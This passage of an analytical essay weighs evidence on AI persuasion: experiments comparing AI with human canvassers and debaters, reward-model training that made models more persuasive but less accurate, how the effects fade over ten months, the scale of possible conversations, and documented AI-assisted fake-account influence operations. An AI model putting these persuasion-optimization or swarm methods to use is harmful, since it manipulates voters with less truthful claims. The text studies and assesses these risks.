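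Pooled practice doesn't explain the AI's lead either. The AI had the same weights when it was slowed to the debaters' pace, yet it only matched them. Training explains how it could match coached champions at that pace, but its winning margin came from writing more.

That kind of advantage can't grow very far, because somebody has to read the text. Six replies of 294 words come to about 1,760 words, or more than seven minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. A participant who did nothing but read for 14 minutes would get through about 3,400 words, so AI could at most double what it wrote. Suppose that persuasiveness keeps rising with the logarithm of the number of claims, as it did between the slowed and the full-speed AI. Doubling the claims would then add

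4.2 × ln 2 ÷ ln(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.6 points

A model could also pack more claims into each sentence, but people can only take in so many.

People might also write faster outside the laboratory. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the humans' messages, and the persuaders couldn't start typing while their partner was writing. Campaign staff with a file of prepared answers would be quicker. They could also paste in replies from a chatbot, but then the comparison would no longer be between people and AI.

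### Ten thousand conversations of practice

The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They shifted opinion on policy questions by 6.9 points. The laypeople from the tournament, who had practised in about 13 conversations, shifted it by 7.2 points.

This counts against Steinhardt's argument about manipulation, which relies on skill growing with practice. If experience had steadily improved the canvassers' persuasion, they should have beaten a group of talented amateurs. The researchers also estimated that persuaders typically differed from their group's average by only about 0.7 points, so even an unusually gifted one gained much less from talent than AI gained from writing more.

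Several things limit what this result shows. Canvassers normally ask for money, often face to face, but here they had to type arguments about government policy. The researchers had also chosen the amateurs for talent, so the comparison mixes the effects of practice and selection. The 19 canvassers all came from one firm, and with so few people, the group's average is uncertain by about 1.5 points in either direction.

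The canvassers' past practice also gave them limited feedback, because a canvasser learns at once whether a stranger gives money but not whether the stranger has changed their mind about a policy. A career of 10,000 conversations may have taught them plenty about raising donations but little about changing policy views, which the experiment measured. The donation study partly addresses this objection, since it tested canvassers on the charity their firm knew best and AI still raised far more. However, the canvassers were still working in an unfamiliar medium.

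In two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 of the debaters got better feedback. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. But eight hours and about 25 live conversations are very little practice compared with the million hours in Steinhardt's argument, and typing speed limited how much the debaters could copy from the AI.

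### Training on conversations with measured results

A direct test of Steinhardt's idea would let a model learn from many attempts at persuasion and check whether it got better. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) came closest, with three experiments covering 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. As in the later study, people rated a political statement before and after a conversation. These ratings measured whether each attempt had worked, information that an ordinary chatbot lacks.

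For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers selected about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations and trained models to imitate them. For reward modelling, they used 56,283 conversations to train a separate version of GPT-4o to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each of its turns, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

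| Training | Models | Gain in persuasiveness (points) | Starting level (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating successful conversations | Open Llama models | 0.26 (could be chance) | 7.3 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | Open Llama models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | Commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |

The starting levels come from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in the version that the journal *Science* accepted.

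Learning from conversations made the open models almost a third more persuasive. The smallest of them, with 8 billion weights, went from about 6 points to 9 and caught up with a version of GPT-4o that is far larger and more expensive to run. Someone with a modest budget could apparently use the same method to make a free model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one was in 2024.

The gain was only about 6% for the commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variety to choose from. The same lack of variety limits repeated attempts by copies of one model. The researchers consider their result a minimum for the open models too, because the candidate replies all followed the same instructions and more varied ones might have helped.

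The reward model made the open models more persuasive but lowered the share of their claims that checkers rated accurate by 2.2 percentage points. Imitating successful conversations raised that share by 4.9 points but made the models hardly any more persuasive. The largest trade-off was between two releases of GPT-4o. The version from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

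False claims were probably a by-product of saying more, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A developer who rewards only persuasion could still end up with a much less truthful model.

The conversations averaged nine minutes, so the 56,283 used for the reward model contain about 8,400 hours of practice. That is about four years of full-time work for one person, and less than a hundredth of Steinhardt's million hours. The reward model added 2.3 points on the open models. The study tested only this one quantity of data, so it can't show whether 100 times as much would add another ten points or almost nothing.

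The method was also weaker than the one Steinhardt had in mind. The reward model was trained on the conversations, but the weights of the model that generated the replies didn't change. The researchers trained the reward model only once and didn't retrain it on people's reactions to the improved system. Cursor's experience with its code editor suggests that repeated rounds of training bring modest further gains but also teach the model ways to exploit its reward.

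Other changes had effects of similar size and required no practice. An instruction to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a plain instruction to be persuasive. Models trained with ten times as much computing were 1.6 points more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points. When the researchers combined the most effective choices of model, instructions and training, they estimated an average shift of 15.9 points, and 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

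These findings suggest that conversations with measured results are valuable, though none of them resembles a sudden jump. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts from the 2026 experiments. The UK AI Security Institute's policy forbids sharing the rest, partly because transcripts labeled with their effect on people could help someone train a more persuasive model.

### What is left after ten months

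In September 2026, the researchers again contacted the participants from the newer experiments. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people responded, five to ten months (median ten) after their conversations.

| | Immediately | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (could be chance) |

AI had lost 85% of its effect but was still 1.5 points ahead of the human persuaders. In the donation study, participants received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but they analysed it with the same statistical models as before.

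The 2025 study found that 36 to 42% of the effect remained after one month. If opinions had kept drifting back at that rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months, so a small part of the change may be lasting. But that comparison involves different models and issues, and AI's remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

The part of the effect that lasted is evidence that participants weren't only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since people would be unlikely to keep that up for most of a year. But it also means that one conversation with a highly persuasive AI usually leaves a person thinking much as before. No one has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect, a question that matters a great deal for chatbots people use every day.

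### Ten million conversations a day

Since AI's lead within one conversation is moderate and fades, the case for superhuman influence rests more heavily on the number of conversations. That number is easy to calculate:

conversations = persuaders × minutes available ÷ minutes per conversation

At 14 minutes each, a person can hold at most 34 conversations in an eight-hour day (480 ÷ 14), with no breaks and always another listener waiting. An instance can work all day and all night, so 100,000 instances could hold

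100,000 × 1,440 ÷ 14 ≈ 10.3 million conversations a day

Matching the instances would take about 300,000 people. At DeepSeek's cost of roughly four cents an hour for each conversation, running them would cost just under $100,000 a day, although the models in the 2026 experiments probably cost more to run.

AI's advantage over the canvassers is much larger in the number of conversations it could hold than in skill. It was a little less than twice as persuasive, but 100,000 instances could hold about 300 times as many conversations in a day as a firm with 1,000 canvassers.

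Holding many conversations at once also helps an operator limit how much the effect fades before a vote. The firm with 1,000 canvassers would need about ten months to hold 10.3 million conversations, and by the end the effect on the first people it spoke to would be nearly gone. AI could hold them all on the day before the vote, when the full effect would still count. This may be the strongest practical reason why simultaneous conversations matter for persuasion, and it requires no more skill than current models have.

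Holding 10.3 million conversations in one day would require about 10 million people willing to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with an AI system that day. The participants in the experiments had signed up for surveys and were paid about £12 an hour. At that rate, each listener would be paid £2.80 per conversation, and 10.3 million conversations would cost about £29 million, hundreds of times as much as the computing.

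Without payment, most people would presumably ignore the message. If one in a hundred agreed to talk, a country with 50 million voters would have 500,000 listeners. Fewer than 5,000 instances could talk with all of them in a day, so the operator would gain nothing from the other 95,000.

Hackenburg and colleagues make much the same point in discussing the limits of their findings. Online platforms and messaging services control who can contact whom, and they may tighten their checks as AI improves. The number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness, so exposure may matter more than skill. People could also learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as coming from AI, although labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive so far.

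Talking with each person separately also has only a limited advantage over broadcasting. In the 2025 experiments, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The message therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, and it takes less than a minute to read. A politician with a television audience of 10 million could persuade far more people without personal conversations than an AI that nobody answers. However, the people in the experiment had agreed to read the message, while a television audience may not be paying attention.

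Companies that run general-purpose chatbots already have listeners, because people choose to talk to their chatbots, sometimes about politics. Such a company doesn't have to get past a platform's checks or pay anyone to listen, so the experiments' limits on access and attention are much weaker for it. It could influence opinion by deciding which positions its chatbot will argue for, and the effect might not have time to fade in a user who comes back every week. But its users haven't asked for 14 minutes of one-sided argument, and many would probably notice if they got it.

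### Coordinated accounts in real campaigns

An operator without a popular chatbot can try to reach people on social media, using accounts that pose as ordinary users. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might change such operations. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue common goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. The agents also need little human supervision and can work on several platforms.

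One person could run thousands of invented characters this way. The agents could make millions of small comparisons between different wordings and share the successful ones with each other, without changing any weights. But their feedback would mostly be likes, shares and replies, which measure attention, and a post can get a lot of attention without changing anyone's mind.

Schroeder and colleagues worry at least as much about false agreement. If 50 apparently unconnected neighbours all express the same opinion, a reader may take it for the local view. A single instance couldn't create that impression, however well it argued, so experiments that give each person one partner don't test this use of many simultaneous conversations. The researchers present false consensus mostly as something that could happen rather than something that already has.

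Schroeder and colleagues' main example from before generative AI is the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016. In that operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues partly attribute the lack of effect to the cost and slow pace of human operators, which AI could remove. They add that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, so votes and opinions aren't the only measure of its success.

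Many operations that use AI are not swarms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of Africa, distinguishes swarms from simple networks of automated accounts and from people who use AI to manage many accounts. The distinction matters here because only a swarm would adapt to its audience faster than its human operators could.

Networks with some of these features have existed for a while. Before the 2024 US election, researchers at Clemson University found at least 686 accounts that used language models to reply to real users' posts, according to DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024). Elise Thomas, a researcher who discovered a different network, told DW that it didn't seem to generate much real engagement. Some of the accounts in that network had posted that they were AI models made by OpenAI.

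Better evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One commercial platform used Claude to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies in Malaysia and managed more than 1,000 fake accounts on X. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) notes that the platform's engagement figures came from its own tools and that Anthropic could not verify them.

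A French advertising agency ran another of these operations, using about 70 fake local news sites, as many matching X accounts and more than 250 accounts for posting comments. Shivam (2026), in *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams*, reports that the agency published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and that most of the articles attracted little attention from real readers. Claude rewrote the same story for different political audiences, but people still chose the aims. Neither operation, as described, had agents that adjusted to their audience on their own.

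In the 2026 US midterm campaign, inauthentic accounts also produced many posts but drew a small share of views. Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, examined about 168,000 accounts that discussed six races and classified about 19,300 as fake or coordinated. About one post in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity, but real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). People ran some of the fake accounts. Cyabra found no evidence that the inauthentic activity had changed votes.

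Russian operators probably used AI to make two fake videos about a Senate candidate, but they relied on people with an existing audience to spread them. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that a network of 15 automated accounts shared the original post at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and one of the two fakes reached roughly 857,000 views within a day.

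DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether these campaigns change public opinion. The evidence is also much better for public posts than for private messages. Anthropic's report includes a scam that used thousands of fake dating profiles, which resembles Steinhardt's con artist much more than a fake news site does. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. Researchers who count posts and views on social media would miss those conversations.
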